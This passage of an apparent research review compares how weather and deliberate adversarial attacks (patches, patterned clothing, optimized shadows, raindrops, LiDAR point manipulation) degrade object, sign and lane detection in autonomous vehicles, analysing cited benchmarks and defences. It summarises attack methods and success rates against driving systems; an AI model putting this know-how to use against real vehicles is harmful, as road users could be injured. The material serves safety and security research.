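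The largest study, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), covers 61 object detectors and 76 segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. It gives each model one score for its worst result across the attacks and another for its worst result across the corruptions at severity 3. For detectors, the two scores were not correlated. Detectors that did well on clean images also tended to do well on corrupted ones, but they were no more likely than others to do well under attack.

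The lack of correlation is only limited evidence that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. Nearly all the detectors had very low worst-case scores under corruption, because some simulated motion blurs and fogs made them fail almost completely. When every model scores close to zero, the small differences between them are a poor guide to which is more robust. The same problem affected the segmentation models, almost all of which failed under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. When the attacks were instead limited by the total size of the change, the two kinds of robustness were positively but not strongly correlated. The benchmark reports these correlations in plots and words, without coefficients.

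In the benchmark, models built on transformers, a newer type of network, handled corruptions clearly better than most models built on older convolutional networks. Detectors of the two types performed about equally well under attack. A manufacturer that switched to a transformer for better performance in rain should therefore not expect much extra protection from attacks.

Most of these images are everyday photographs, not road scenes, but for segmentation the benchmark also uses real photographs of fog, night, rain and snow to test models trained on city streets. The models' scores in these conditions correlated very strongly with their average over the simulated corruptions, but only weakly with their scores on simulated fog alone. When ranking models, the average over a broad set of simulated corruptions therefore seems a reasonable substitute for tests in real bad weather, unlike the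 score on simulated fog alone.

In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) tested four LiDAR detectors against five attacks, but not against weather. Their results show why there may be no single answer for "attacks". The table shows how much of its average precision for cars each detector lost on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings.

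| Detector | Attack that shifts points | Attack that adds points | Attack that removes points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| PointPillars | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% |

The ranking for shifted points is the exact reverse of the ranking for added points, so tau is −1. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D divide space into small cubes and rely on fine geometric detail, which small shifts disturb. PillarNeSt and PointPillars group points into vertical columns. This coarser grouping absorbs small shifts, but extra points can easily change a column's contents. No ranking of these four detectors in snow could match both attack rankings.

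A weather test for the same detectors would be easy to design. Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, train detectors on simulated rain and snow and on point clouds with points randomly removed, added or shifted. Chandorkar and colleagues remove, add or shift points deliberately in their attacks. Testing the same detectors on both random and deliberate changes would show whether weakness to randomly added points predicts weakness to deliberately chosen ones.

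### Defences against both kinds of perturbation

Han and colleagues' training raised the detectors' average precision under corruption by 4.03 percentage points and made them faster, but the evaluation did not include attacks, so a manufacturer could not tell from it whether the new detectors are harder or easier to attack. Three other defences have results relevant to both corruption and attacks.

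Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, combine several defenses. The car has two forward cameras, one for medium and one for long range. The software coarsens and smooths the images to remove fine patterns, then runs a detector trained to give less extreme scores. It gives priority to the camera with the less uncertain result, checks the cameras against each other and takes a vote over five to seven images.

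Mean average precision rose from 70.2% with an ordinary detector to 79.8%, and the attack success rate fell from 37.4% to 18.2%. The vote made the largest single contribution to that fall, cutting the rate from 23.6% to 18.2%. Mean average precision rose from 51.2% to 75.3% at night and from 48.6% to 72.8% in rain.

The name "attack success rate" is misleading here because Joshi and colleagues count every perturbed sign or light that the detector gets wrong, whether the perturbation is a digital attack or rain, glare or dirt. The pooled rate halved, but this could be mainly because the system got better in rain. They report separate rates for two similar-looking problems, 31.2% for natural obstructions and 34.7% for adversarial patches, but not how much the defence changed each one. An attack that targeted the defence itself succeeded 26.4% of the time, so part of the protection depends on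 the attacker not knowing about the defence.

The defence also has practical drawbacks. Processing takes 16.6 milliseconds, and the vote can delay a decision by 167 to 233 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 to 3.2 metres. With only one camera, mean average precision drops by 18.3%. In combined rain, fog and darkness, mean average precision stays below 50% even with the full defence. Voting also works better against raindrops than stickers, because a raindrop may spoil two images out of seven, but if a sticker fools the detector in every image, the vote gives the wrong result.

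Zhuo and colleagues' defence uses memory differently. It predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's own movement, then keeps only the information from the camera images that fits this prediction. They trained it on two attacks and three natural corruptions, then tested it on these plus one attack and four corruptions not used in training. With the defence, BEVFormer's average score rose from 26.0 to 39.2 under natural corruptions and from 19.3 to 39.1 under attacks. Its score on clean images did not fall.

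This is the clearest sign that one repair can work against both causes, since the gains are large and extend to unfamiliar perturbations. The repair reduced speed from 2.7 to 2.4 images a second and increased memory use from 8.4 to 9.8 gigabytes. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 5.8 metres between images with the defence and 5.1 without it, so even the undefended version was slow. The attacks were standard methods, and Joshi and colleagues' experience suggests that an attacker who knew about the prediction step would do better.

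*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) applies adversarial training to every stage of two driving systems. It measures the average distance between the planned and recorded paths over the next three seconds.

| System | Clean, before | Clean, after | PGD attack, before | PGD attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 1.28 m | 2.43 m | 1.72 m |
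| VAD | 0.73 m | 1.08 m | 0.93 m | 0.89 m |

Adversarial training reduced UniAD's error by 0.71 metres under attack but increased it by 0.20 metres in ordinary driving, which might be worth it. It reduced VAD's error by only 0.04 metres under attack and increased it by 0.35 metres in ordinary driving. After training, VAD planned better under attack than without one, so the attack can't have been an effective test of its planning. The paper also reports better resilience to natural corruption, whereas adversarial training made Ford and colleagues' image classifier worse in fog.

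### Fog and attacks have no common scale

In *Safety2Drive*, the camera detector scored 0.20 in snow and 0.37 under FGSM. Both scores depend on the chosen strength, so they don't establish that snow is more dangerous than FGSM. Snow severity is a software setting, and level 3 doesn't correspond to any particular size of attack. A tester who allowed FGSM larger changes could reverse the order.

Zhuo and colleagues' settings show how arbitrary the severity levels are. Their three levels use fog densities of 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5, so the fog becomes four times as dense between levels 1 and 2 but only 25% denser between levels 2 and 3. For darkness, they multiply the brightness by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3, so the last two levels are almost the same. FGSM can change a pixel by at most 1, 2 or 4 steps out of 255. Averages over "three severity levels" therefore combine quite different ranges.

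Measuring every perturbation by how much it changes the pixels would not solve the problem. At the darkest level, a medium-grey pixel drops from 128 to about 38, a change more than 20 times as large as the strongest FGSM attack allows. Yet BEVFormer's average score was lower under FGSM (21.5) than in darkness (28.1). The direction of a change matters more than its size, as the geometry of random errors and attacks would suggest.

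Ranking models avoids part of the difficulty, since it does not require level 3 fog to equal any particular attack. But the rankings still depend on how strong the fog and the attack are, because a test cannot separate models if it is so weak that they all pass or so strong that they all fail.

A more informative test would increase each perturbation until the detector fails and report that point in physical units. For fog, this could be the visibility in metres at which the car no longer recognises a stop sign in time. For a patch, it could be the smallest size that fools the detector, together with what the attacker needs to know about the detector. Engineers could then compare the visibility figure with the operational design domain and use the patch result to rate attack feasibility, without converting one into the other.

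### Averages hide the worst case

Averaging over driving situations makes some sense for weather because, unlike an attack, weather isn't timed to coincide with the situations a system handles worst. The average should still give more weight to common situations, and it can hide serious failures. In *Safety2Drive*, PointPillars' average precision in rain was 0.42 across situations, but it was 0.91 when a car ahead left the lane and 0.09 at a stationary obstacle.

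An unweighted average is hard to justify for attacks, because an attacker can choose the situation and the method. The patch lowered the camera detector's average score to 0.72, and the camouflage lowered it to 0.74. If an attacker used the more effective of the two in each of the eight situations, the average would be 0.63. If the attacker also chose the situation, the score would be 0.38.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* scores models by their worst results on both kinds of perturbation, which suits attacks but can be too harsh for weather. One extreme simulated blur can determine a model's corruption score even if cars almost never encounter it. A fairer comparison would use the worst result for attacks and, for weather, both a weighted average and the worst result within the operational design domain.

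Average precision can miss dangerous errors. Chandorkar and colleagues found that a detector under attack often still found a car but misjudged which way the car was facing. Planning software uses this direction to predict where the car will go, so a detection that counts as correct could still lead to a bad decision.

### Each run has only one cause

Side-by-side tests can miss a failure that needs both causes, as in the example of fog and radar jamming. This can happen even with a single camera. Suppose a stop sign's detection score is 0.95 on a clear day and the threshold is 0.75. If fog and an adversarial patch each lower the score by 0.12, the car passes each test with a score of 0.83. If the losses add up, the score is only 0.71 with both present, and the car misses the sign.

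The loss from an attack and a natural perturbation together may not equal the sum of their separate losses. For two natural conditions, Joshi and colleagues report that mean average precision fell by 18.5% in rain, 22.1% at night and 37.2% in rain at night, a little less than the sum. Fog could blur a patch enough to stop it working, or it could remove the details that had let the detector recognise the sign despite the patch. The separate scores of 0.83 are compatible with all of these outcomes.

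## Experiments that combine bad weather with altered signs and patches

Measuring how fog changes a patch's effect requires runs with both, with fog alone, with the patch alone and with neither. Few studies report all four. The largest simulation study of stop signs combines weather with altered signs but doesn't report the runs needed to tell whether one makes the other worse. A study of pedestrian detection does report them. Its patterned clothing hid more people in foggy rain than the separate results for clothing and weather would predict, and fewer in heavy rain.

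### Stopping distance on dry and wet roads

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, the source of the stop sign example, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST calculate the stopping distance as the sum of two parts:

reaction distance = *s* × *r* / 3.6

braking distance = *s*² / (250 × *f*)

Here *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* is the reaction time in seconds and *f* is the friction coefficient between tyres and road. At 30 mph (48.29 km/h) with a one-second reaction time, a car covers 13.4 metres before it starts to brake. Braking takes another 12.4 metres on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75), for a total of 25.84 metres, and 37.3 metres on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25), for a total of 50.72 metres.

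Rain therefore almost doubles the distance at which the car has to recognise the sign. But Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road distance in all their simulated runs, even in heavy rain. (They used 25.55 metres rather than 25.84, perhaps because most of the distances they quote are three metres apart and 25.55 was the nearest.) On a wet road, a car that recognised the sign at 25.55 metres would start to brake 12.1 metres before it and, by the same formula, would pass it at about 25 mph, but the run would still count as safe under their test.

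### Five detectors and twelve "adversarial" objects

In each run, a car drives at a constant 30 mph towards a stop sign in the CARLA simulator. Five detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR) score the sign in every image. The researchers set any score below 0.20 to zero and average the five scores. A run passes if the mean reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign and does not drop below 0.75 afterwards.

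This rule is strict because the mean can't exceed 0.6 if two of the five detectors miss the sign, and if one misses it, the other four have to average 0.94. A failed run therefore doesn't mean that any particular detector would have missed the sign. The detectors were trained only on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so a carmaker's own detector might well do better.

The first set of experiments had 972 runs, none of which contained an attack. Cloud, rain, fog, the sun's direction and its height each took three values, and all 3⁵ = 243 combinations were run in four scenes. One scene had a clear view of the sign, two had a parked ambulance hiding part of it, and one had a fire engine behind it that made it harder to pick out. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful, so the researchers concentrated on severe conditions in a second set of 1,056 runs, which also included more objects.

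The full list of "adversarial" objects has twelve entries. Eight are ordinary things near the sign: the two ambulances, the fire engine, a tree, a pole, a pedestrian and two bushes. Three involve tampering: graffiti, an adversarial patch and a lower-resolution copy of the patch. The last is an alternative, low-resolution model of the stop sign. The study therefore mostly uses "adversarial" in its loosest sense, and most of its evidence concerns obstructions that a SOTIF analysis would cover anyway.

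### The altered sign in clear weather and in fog

Vassilev and colleagues describe three runs in which the sign's contrast, texture and colour differed from normal. They don't make clear which of the twelve entries they mean, and it could even be the low-resolution model.

| Conditions | Height of the sun | Mean score at 25.55 m | Mean stays above 0.75 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75° | About 0.40 | About 8 m |
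| Glare | −10° | About 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Fog and low light | 10° | About 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

With a plain sign in clear weather, the mean passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance, so all three altered-sign runs clearly failed. At 25.55 metres, the foggy run was by far the worst. Closer to the sign the order reversed, and the mean settled above the threshold about three metres earlier in fog than in clear weather, which shows that the score at a single distance is an unreliable way to rank conditions. The earlier rise in fog would not have helped the car, because the reaction distance alone is 13.4 metres and the car would have reached the sign before it began to brake.

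The glare run is also doubtful. The researchers attribute its result to a sun directly in front of the car, but a height of −10° puts the sun below the horizon. They describe the same setting as night in the first set of experiments. The run more likely shows the altered sign at dusk. If so, dusk made no difference at the stopping distance.

### The control runs that would prove an interaction

It is tempting to conclude from 0.40 and 0.02 that fog makes the alteration more dangerous. Statisticians would call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on the presence of the other. For the mean score at the stopping distance, it is

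(altered sign in fog − plain sign in fog) − (altered sign in clear weather − plain sign in clear weather)

A negative result means that the alteration lowers the score more in fog than in clear weather. The plain sign's score in the same fog is missing. Suppose the plain sign scores 0.95 in clear weather and the alteration lowers that score by 0.55. The table shows what the reported 0.02 would mean for three possible values of the missing score.

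| Plain sign in fog | Cost of the alteration in fog | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | Fog makes the alteration more harmful |
| 0.57 | 0.55 | The two effects simply add up |
| 0.02 | 0 | Fog alone hides the sign |

Separate tests would badly underestimate the danger in the first case. In the last case, the alteration would be irrelevant, and an ordinary fog test would find the whole problem.

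The sun was much lower in the foggy run than in the clear one, so adding a run with the plain sign in fog would not be enough to separate the effects of the sign, the fog and the sun. That takes 2³ = 8 runs, and each should be repeated because the scores can jump by several tenths within three metres. Vassilev and colleagues say they tested all combinations of their settings, so their data may already contain most of these runs.

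In the ambulance runs, the ambulance caused most of the failure, though the researchers attribute it to the combination of the ambulance and heavy rain. The mean score at the stopping distance was about 0.05 with both, but it was already about zero in a clear-weather control run with the same degree of obstruction. The mean passed 0.75 at roughly 13 metres in clear weather and 11 to 12 metres in rain, so the rain reduced that distance by a metre or two.

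A test of an attack also needs a harmless alteration of the same size, to show that the detector is responding to the computed pattern and not just to a covered surface. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) includes such a control in an outdoor test. The detector found a pedestrian with a blank sheet of paper at a confidence above 0.9, but missed the same pedestrian with a printed patch. The researchers could not keep weather, light and positions strictly the same between recordings, which would be a serious problem in an outdoor experiment measuring how weather and patches interact.

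Conditions are much easier to hold constant in simulation. *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on detectors, renders identical scenes with 23 different attacks and with two controls, plain objects and objects with random noise on them. The scenes cover ten weather conditions, and the benchmark runs 48 detectors on them.

### A pattern that hides pedestrians in five kinds of weather

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the *PADetBench* software to test patterned clothing that hides pedestrians from roadside cameras. The simulated camera pointed down at 60° from 8 to 12 metres away, and the pedestrians faced eight different directions. The pattern had five versions, each computed against a different detector.

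The highest attack success rate was 79.17%, which one version of the pattern reached on a clear night and another reached in both fog and foggy rain. This rate includes pedestrians the detector missed even without the pattern, which were 30.56% on the clear night, 26.39% in fog and 13.89% in foggy rain. Of these three results, the pattern therefore added the most misses in foggy rain.

Huang and colleagues report these unpatterned runs, so the interaction can be calculated. On a sunny day, the five versions raised the share of missed pedestrians by an average of 31.3 percentage points. The "expected" column below adds this amount to the share missed without the pattern in each kind of weather. The last column shows by how many points the pattern reduced average precision.

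| Weather | Missed without pattern | Missed with pattern | Expected if effects add up | Loss of average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 5.6% | 36.8% | – | 22.3 |
| Clear night | 30.6% | 70.2% | 61.8% | 15.6 |
| Hard rain | 6.9% | 32.5% | 38.2% | 12.7 |
| Fog | 26.4% | 67.5% | 57.7% | 22.1 |
| Foggy rain | 13.9% | 65.2% | 45.2% | 30.3 |

In foggy rain, the detector's miss rate for pedestrians was 20 percentage points higher than the separate effects would predict, and the pattern also reduced average precision more than it did in sunshine. A safety team and a security team that tested separately and added their results would have seriously underestimated the combined effect. In hard rain, the pattern did less damage than in sunshine on both measures.

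At night and in fog, the pattern hid more people than expected but reduced average precision no more than on a sunny day. A plausible explanation is that at night the detector scores more pedestrians only just above its detection threshold, even when they wear plain clothes, so a drop in score that would be harmless in sunshine is enough to hide them. The pattern itself need not work any better in the dark, but the car or camera still misses the person.

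These figures are less precise than they look. Each pattern had 3,600 images, or 720 for each kind of weather if the split was equal, but 26 of the 30 percentages are multiples of 1/72, which suggests that many images were near-duplicates. With about 72 independent cases per condition, the six-point shortfall in hard rain could easily be chance. The 20-point excess in foggy rain is harder to dismiss. Oddly, without the pattern the detector did better in foggy rain than in fog alone, presumably because the simulated fog was thinner when combined with rain.

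The weather test also lacked a harmless pattern for comparison. In a separate test against an older detector, white, grey and random patterns caused misses in 13% to 17% of cases, compared with 89.71% for the computed pattern. Most of the effect in good conditions therefore comes from the pattern's design, but it is unknown whether this also holds in fog.

Huang and colleagues also tested the pattern on recordings from cars, whose cameras do not see people from above as a roadside camera does. The detector, which combines successive images from several cameras, missed 36% of its targets without the pattern and 66% with it.

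### Hiding a real object and creating a false one

In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) place a poster that resembles the road surface in front of a car, which makes the car's detector report a vehicle that doesn't exist. They did not test the attack in rain or at night, but suspect that it would do poorly because the camera would lose much of the pattern. They point out that such detectors already struggle to find real vehicles at night.

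This seems to contradict the results for the pedestrian pattern, but the two attacks have opposite aims. Let *b* be a real object's score in good weather and *w* the amount that bad weather takes off it. Let *a* be the effect of the attack in good weather and *k* the fraction of this effect that survives in bad weather. A simple model then gives:

- Hiding an object: the score is *b* − *a* in good weather and *b* − *w* − *ka* in bad weather.
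- Creating an object: the score is *a* in good weather and *ka* in bad weather.

If *k* is below 1, bad weather always hinders an attacker who wants to make the detector report an object that isn't there. It helps an attacker who wants to hide an object whenever *w* is greater than (1 − *k*)*a*, that is, when the weather makes the object harder to detect by more than it weakens the pattern.

For example, suppose the detection threshold is 0.50, a pedestrian scores 0.90 and a pattern lowers that score by 0.35. On a sunny day, the score is 0.55 and the detector finds the pedestrian. If fog lowers the score by 0.20 and leaves 80% of the pattern's effect, the score falls to 0.42 and the detector misses the pedestrian. If a pattern instead creates a false vehicle that scores 0.60 in sunshine, the same fog would leave 80% of that score, or 0.48, and the detector would no longer report the vehicle.

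The model also explains the result in hard rain. The rain raised the miss rate for pedestrians in plain clothes only from 5.6% to 6.9%, so *w* was small. If the rain blurred the pattern even slightly, the attack would lose more than it gained.

Outdoor tests of both kinds of attack in sun and shade provide some support. Wang and colleagues' poster created a false vehicle in 49.4% of images in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tests patches that hide cars from an overhead camera. A roof patch cut the detector's score to about a quarter of its normal value in both sun and shade on one car, and to 29% in sun and 20% in shade on another. The hiding attack therefore worked at least as well in shade as in sun, while the creating attack's success rate fell by almost half.

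In simulated tests, Woo and Lee edited aerial images to add rain, fog or snow, or to change the brightness or colour, and left some images unchanged. They measured mean average precision with and without a patch on each car's roof.

| Roof patch | Original images | Images with simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 34.2% |
| Random pattern | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| Computed pattern | 6.0% | 7.1% |

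The weather made cars harder to detect when they had no patch or a random one, but slightly easier to detect when they had the computed one, so it weakened this hiding attack. The same small improvement in detection occurred for all six computed patches in the study, which differed in position and preparation. The computed patches had probably already prevented almost all detections, so *w* had little left to remove, while the weather's damage to the pattern still made the patches less effective. Woo and Lee pooled all the weather effects, so fog could still have helped the attack while another condition hindered it.

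Mean average precision was 14.0 points higher with the random patch than with the computed patch on the original images, and 9.4 points higher in simulated weather, so the computed pattern's advantage shrank. Without the random patch as a control, an experiment could not separate this loss from the effect of covering the roof.

The aim of an attack probably explains part of the difference, but the existing comparison doesn't isolate it. Wang and colleagues say that their poster needs accurate colours because it has to look like asphalt, and that an earlier poster with vivid colours is less sensitive to light. The asphalt-coloured poster may therefore do badly in shade because it is camouflaged, whatever its aim. The pedestrian results also come from simulation and a different type of detector. A better test would compare a hiding pattern and a creating pattern with similarly vivid colours,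 using the same detector and camera in the same fog.

Control tests without the attack would also matter more for hiding attacks than for posters that create false vehicles. Detectors rarely report a vehicle on an empty stretch of road. In Wang and colleagues' digital tests, this happened in at most 1.5% of attempts without a poster, so nearly every false vehicle near a poster is due to the poster. Bad weather, however, hides real objects even without an attack, so a hiding attack's success rate in fog means little unless the researchers also report how many objects the fog hid on its own.

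Few results show how altered signs and patches perform in bad weather. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that weather can greatly reduce the effect of patches, and that researchers have largely not studied how robust patches are under diverse conditions. They do not report separate results for different weather in their own outdoor tests.

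### Scores that rise and then collapse

Combined runs can also show how detection fails over time. The simplest failure is late detection, as with the parked ambulance, where the mean score stayed near zero until the car was too close to stop.

In a second failure mode, the score rises and then collapses. When the altered sign appeared in clear weather, the mean score was about 0.65 until the car was 34.55 metres away, then fell to 0.15 within three metres. It recovered to 0.70 at 22.55 metres, dropped to 0.42 at 16.55 and settled above the threshold only at about 8 metres. Planning software that acted on each new score might start to brake and then stop braking. Natural causes can have a similar effect. In a rainy night run with the ambulance, the mean score rose to 0.68 and fell to 0.55 three metres later. An engineer therefore can't infer an attack from a collapse in a recording.

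Vassilev and colleagues saw the score collapse on a real road as well. They drove a test car towards a stop sign at 10 mph with a person standing in front of the sign. The mean score passed the 0.75 threshold at about 28 metres and stayed high until about 12 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres. It passed the threshold again at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of about 6 metres. The driver had slowed to about 5 mph, so the sign went undetected for over a second. A test that checked the score only at the stopping distance would have passed this run.

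In the third failure mode, all five detectors miss the sign at once. This happened in a second road test, at 25 mph, again with a person in front of the sign. The mean score was about zero from 39 metres down to the stopping distance of 19 metres. Engineers often treat disagreement between detectors as a warning, but here the detectors hardly differed. The scoring rule contributes to this problem because it would turn scores of 0.02, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.19 all into zero, removing the spread between them. The detectors were also trained on the same photographs, so they may well share blind spots.

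These two road tests are the study's only evidence from outside the simulator. They confirm that an obstruction can cause late or unstable detection. Neither test involved an altered sign or bad weather, so they can't confirm the simulated results for tampering or fog. The test car had LiDAR and radar, but the researchers used only its camera.

A brief collapse matters more with some tracking software than with others. Huang and colleagues tested four trackers on pedestrians with and without their pattern. With DeepSORT, which relies on the detector, the pattern increased the longest loss from 10 images to 74. At 25 images a second, that is about three seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 40 metres. With QDTrack, which also compares the appearance of objects between images, the longest loss stayed at 13 images.

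With an older pattern called AdvReal, DeepSORT's longest loss was shorter, at 39 images, but the track broke up 22.4 times on average, compared with 5.3 times for the newer pattern. A tracker that bridges short gaps would help more against the older pattern. An overall detection rate does not show this difference, so a combined test should also record the longest loss and the number of interruptions. The tracking tests did not vary the weather, and the stop sign runs had no tracker, so it is still unknown whether fog can make short gaps too long for a tracker to bridge.

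## Shadows, wear and rain that can arise by chance or by design

Natural and deliberate shadows can be compared directly, unlike fog and computed attacks, which have no common scale. A tree can cast a shadow across a stop sign, and so can somebody who wants cars to misread it. Researchers can measure what intent adds by comparing the errors caused by random shadows with those caused by the worst shadow a search can find. They can do the same for raindrops, fallen leaves and peeling paint. The best comparisons so far concern raindrops and damaged signs. Most shadow studies measure only natural shadows or only deliberate ones.

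### Things that look like lane markings

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how natural perturbations affect lane detection. Their benchmark, LanEvil++, covers 14 kinds of illusion, which are ordinary features that resemble or hide lane markings, such as tyre marks, repaired cracks, the shadows of railings and wires, and street lights reflected in a wet road. They based the selection partly on American and British crash records that list shadows, glare and blocked views as contributing factors. They built 94 scenes in the CARLA simulator and tested seven lane detectors with and without the illusions.

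Accuracy here is the share of lane points that the detector places within 20 pixels of the correct position. The F1 score is based on whole lanes and falls with both missed and false lanes. A lane counts as correct only if more than 85% of its points are correct. The table gives the average drop across the seven detectors in percentage points.

| Illusion | Loss of accuracy | Loss of F1 score |
|---|---|---|
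| Road damage | 2.59 | 3.92 |
| Pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles in the way | 2.96 | 7.20 |
| Shadows | 7.20 | 12.80 |
| Reflections | 6.95 | 13.39 |
| All illusions | 5.27 | 10.49 |

Shadows reduced accuracy the most, but reflections made the detectors miss slightly more whole lanes. The paper's abstract gives 7.20 points as the largest loss from shadows, but that figure is the average across detectors. One detector, GANet, lost 9.58 points.

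The overall accuracy loss of 5.27 points mostly reflects mild illusions. Accuracy fell by 2.51 points at the mildest of the five severity levels and by 19.07 at the most severe. If all five levels had been weighted equally, the average loss would have been at least 5.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues also ran eight of the scenes with complete driving systems, five times each. They counted a failure when the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. LMDrive's failure rate was 11.25% without illusions and 77.5% with them. OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, deviated by that much in 92.31% of frames on damaged roads, and in one scene tyre marks led it into a wall. Small robots on a model road completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. A second type of robot, steered by language models, completed 23 runs without illusions and 4 with them.

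These failures involve no attacker, though the paper calls their frequency an "attack success rate". LanEvil++ shows that an unlucky combination of sun and railing can cause such failures. Its success rates don't measure how often they would happen on real roads, because the researchers designed each scene to mislead. For the railings, they adjusted the angle of the light until bright lines resembling lane markings fell on the road.

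### Attacks that imitate nature

*Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022) points out that engineers worried about shadows on traffic signs before anyone used them as an attack. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) searched for the shadow shape and position that would make a classifier misclassify a sign, with the shadow's darkness taken from photographs of real shadows. The attack succeeded on 98.23% of American signs and 90.47% of German ones. In an outdoor test with a real shadow on a 25 mph sign, the classifier misclassified all 220 frames of a video, 96% of them as 35 mph. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) extends the attack to Street View pictures of real signs.

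*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a deliberate counterpart to the railing shadows, an attack that uses sunlight to put bright stripes on a shaded stretch of road. In simulation, the stripes made OpenPilot miss a turn, drift into oncoming traffic or leave the road. With the longest stripes, the attack worked in about 93% of cases. In a closed area, a real car running OpenPilot followed the stripes into cardboard barriers. A single stripe never worked, because the car went back to following the kerb or the real markings.

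In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) imitate cracks, rust, dirt and faded paint on signs. They trained an image generator on 2,272 photographs of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones, then searched its output for damage that would cause a classification error. Across eight classifiers, the attack succeeded on an average of 91.4% of signs in one dataset and 93.3% in another.

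In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim (2024) added pictures of leaves to photographs of five signs. After a search for the best position, size and angle, 10 of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf caused an error. The classifier read a merge sign as a pedestrian crossing with 97% confidence, but no leaf made it misread the yield sign. Etim did not test randomly placed leaves, so the result cannot show how much the search contributed to the errors.

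### How much search adds to chance

*AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) compares simulated raindrops placed randomly on a camera lens with drops placed by a search for positions that mislead a classifier. The classifier's accuracy on everyday photographs was 97% with random positions and 40% with the positions the search selected. Another set of positions, not the best the search could find, gave 76%. The drops looked alike in all three cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from their positions.

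Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, sprayed real water drops at random on a sheet of glass, moved the glass in front of a camera for five seconds and checked whether the classifier misread at least one frame. They also used an image generator to search for the drops that would most mislead the classifier. The table lists these results beside those for damaged signs, where the chance figure comes from photographs of real damage.

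| Perturbation | Errors by chance | Errors after search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drops, everyday photographs (Guesmi and colleagues) | 3% | 60% |
| Damage, traffic signs (Irshad and colleagues) | 9.9% | 91.4% |
| Drops, Chinese traffic signs (Liu and colleagues) | 54% within five seconds | 72.6% |
| Drops, German traffic signs (Liu and colleagues) | 59% within five seconds | 66.6% |
| Drops, everyday photographs (Liu and colleagues) | 92% within five seconds | 64.5% |

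In the first two rows, search multiplies the errors by 20 and by 9. In the last three, chance comes close to search or beats it. The main reason is probably the number of tries. If a random arrangement of drops causes an error with probability *p*, the probability of at least one error in *N* independent arrangements is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each arrangement of shadows, wear or rain has a 0.1% chance of causing an error, a thousand independent arrangements have a 63% chance of causing at least one. An attacker can test the thousand on a computer and use one that works, while a fleet of cars encounters them by chance on the road.

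Deliberate attacks, however, are more dangerous than chance errors because the errors they cause are more persistent as well as more frequent. A five-second video at 30 frames a second has 150 frames. If each misread video of a Chinese sign contained just one bad frame, only 0.36% of all frames would be wrong, and tracking software would probably ignore them. In the outdoor test, the shadow found by search fooled the classifier in every frame, and nearly always in the same way, so voting over several frames would not have helped. A test that counts misread images will miss this persistence.

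The figure for damaged signs probably overstates the value of search. Irshad and colleagues set the maximum strength of the damage so that about 98% of attacks would succeed, so their signs may be in worse condition than the real ones. A fair comparison would need random damage of the same severity.

### Is an optimized shadow too improbable to matter?

A safety engineer could object that a shadow found by search might never occur in nature, and that the effort of preparing for it would be better spent on common conditions. There is good evidence for this view. Irshad and colleagues asked 32 people to rate how realistic signs looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Real signs scored 4.17 and signs with damage found by search scored 3.66, but signs with optimized shadows scored only 1.66, lower than those with laser beams. Etim tested leaves that covered between 10% and 50% of the sign. On a standard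 American stop sign, such a leaf would be about 22 to 49 centimetres across, and few trees drop leaves of even the smaller size.

Zhong and colleagues simulated how the adversarial shadows they had found would move with the sun across eight German speed limit signs. The errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. On one sign, the classifier read a limit of 30 as 80 and then as 20 for a total of 2 minutes and 45 seconds. Many similar shadows must therefore also cause errors, which makes it more likely that a tree or lamp post will eventually cast one. But the search favoured shadows that kept working when conditions changed, so other failures may be much more fragile.

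Training on examples found by search also helps classifiers handle natural ones. An ordinary classifier correctly classified 90.1% of signs with real damage. Training on common corruptions such as blur and noise raised this to 93.4%, and training on damage found by search raised it to 95.4%, less than half the ordinary classifier's error rate. When Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on raindrops found by search, the share of signs misclassified through real drops fell from 54% to 27% for Chinese signs and from 59% to 37% for German signs.

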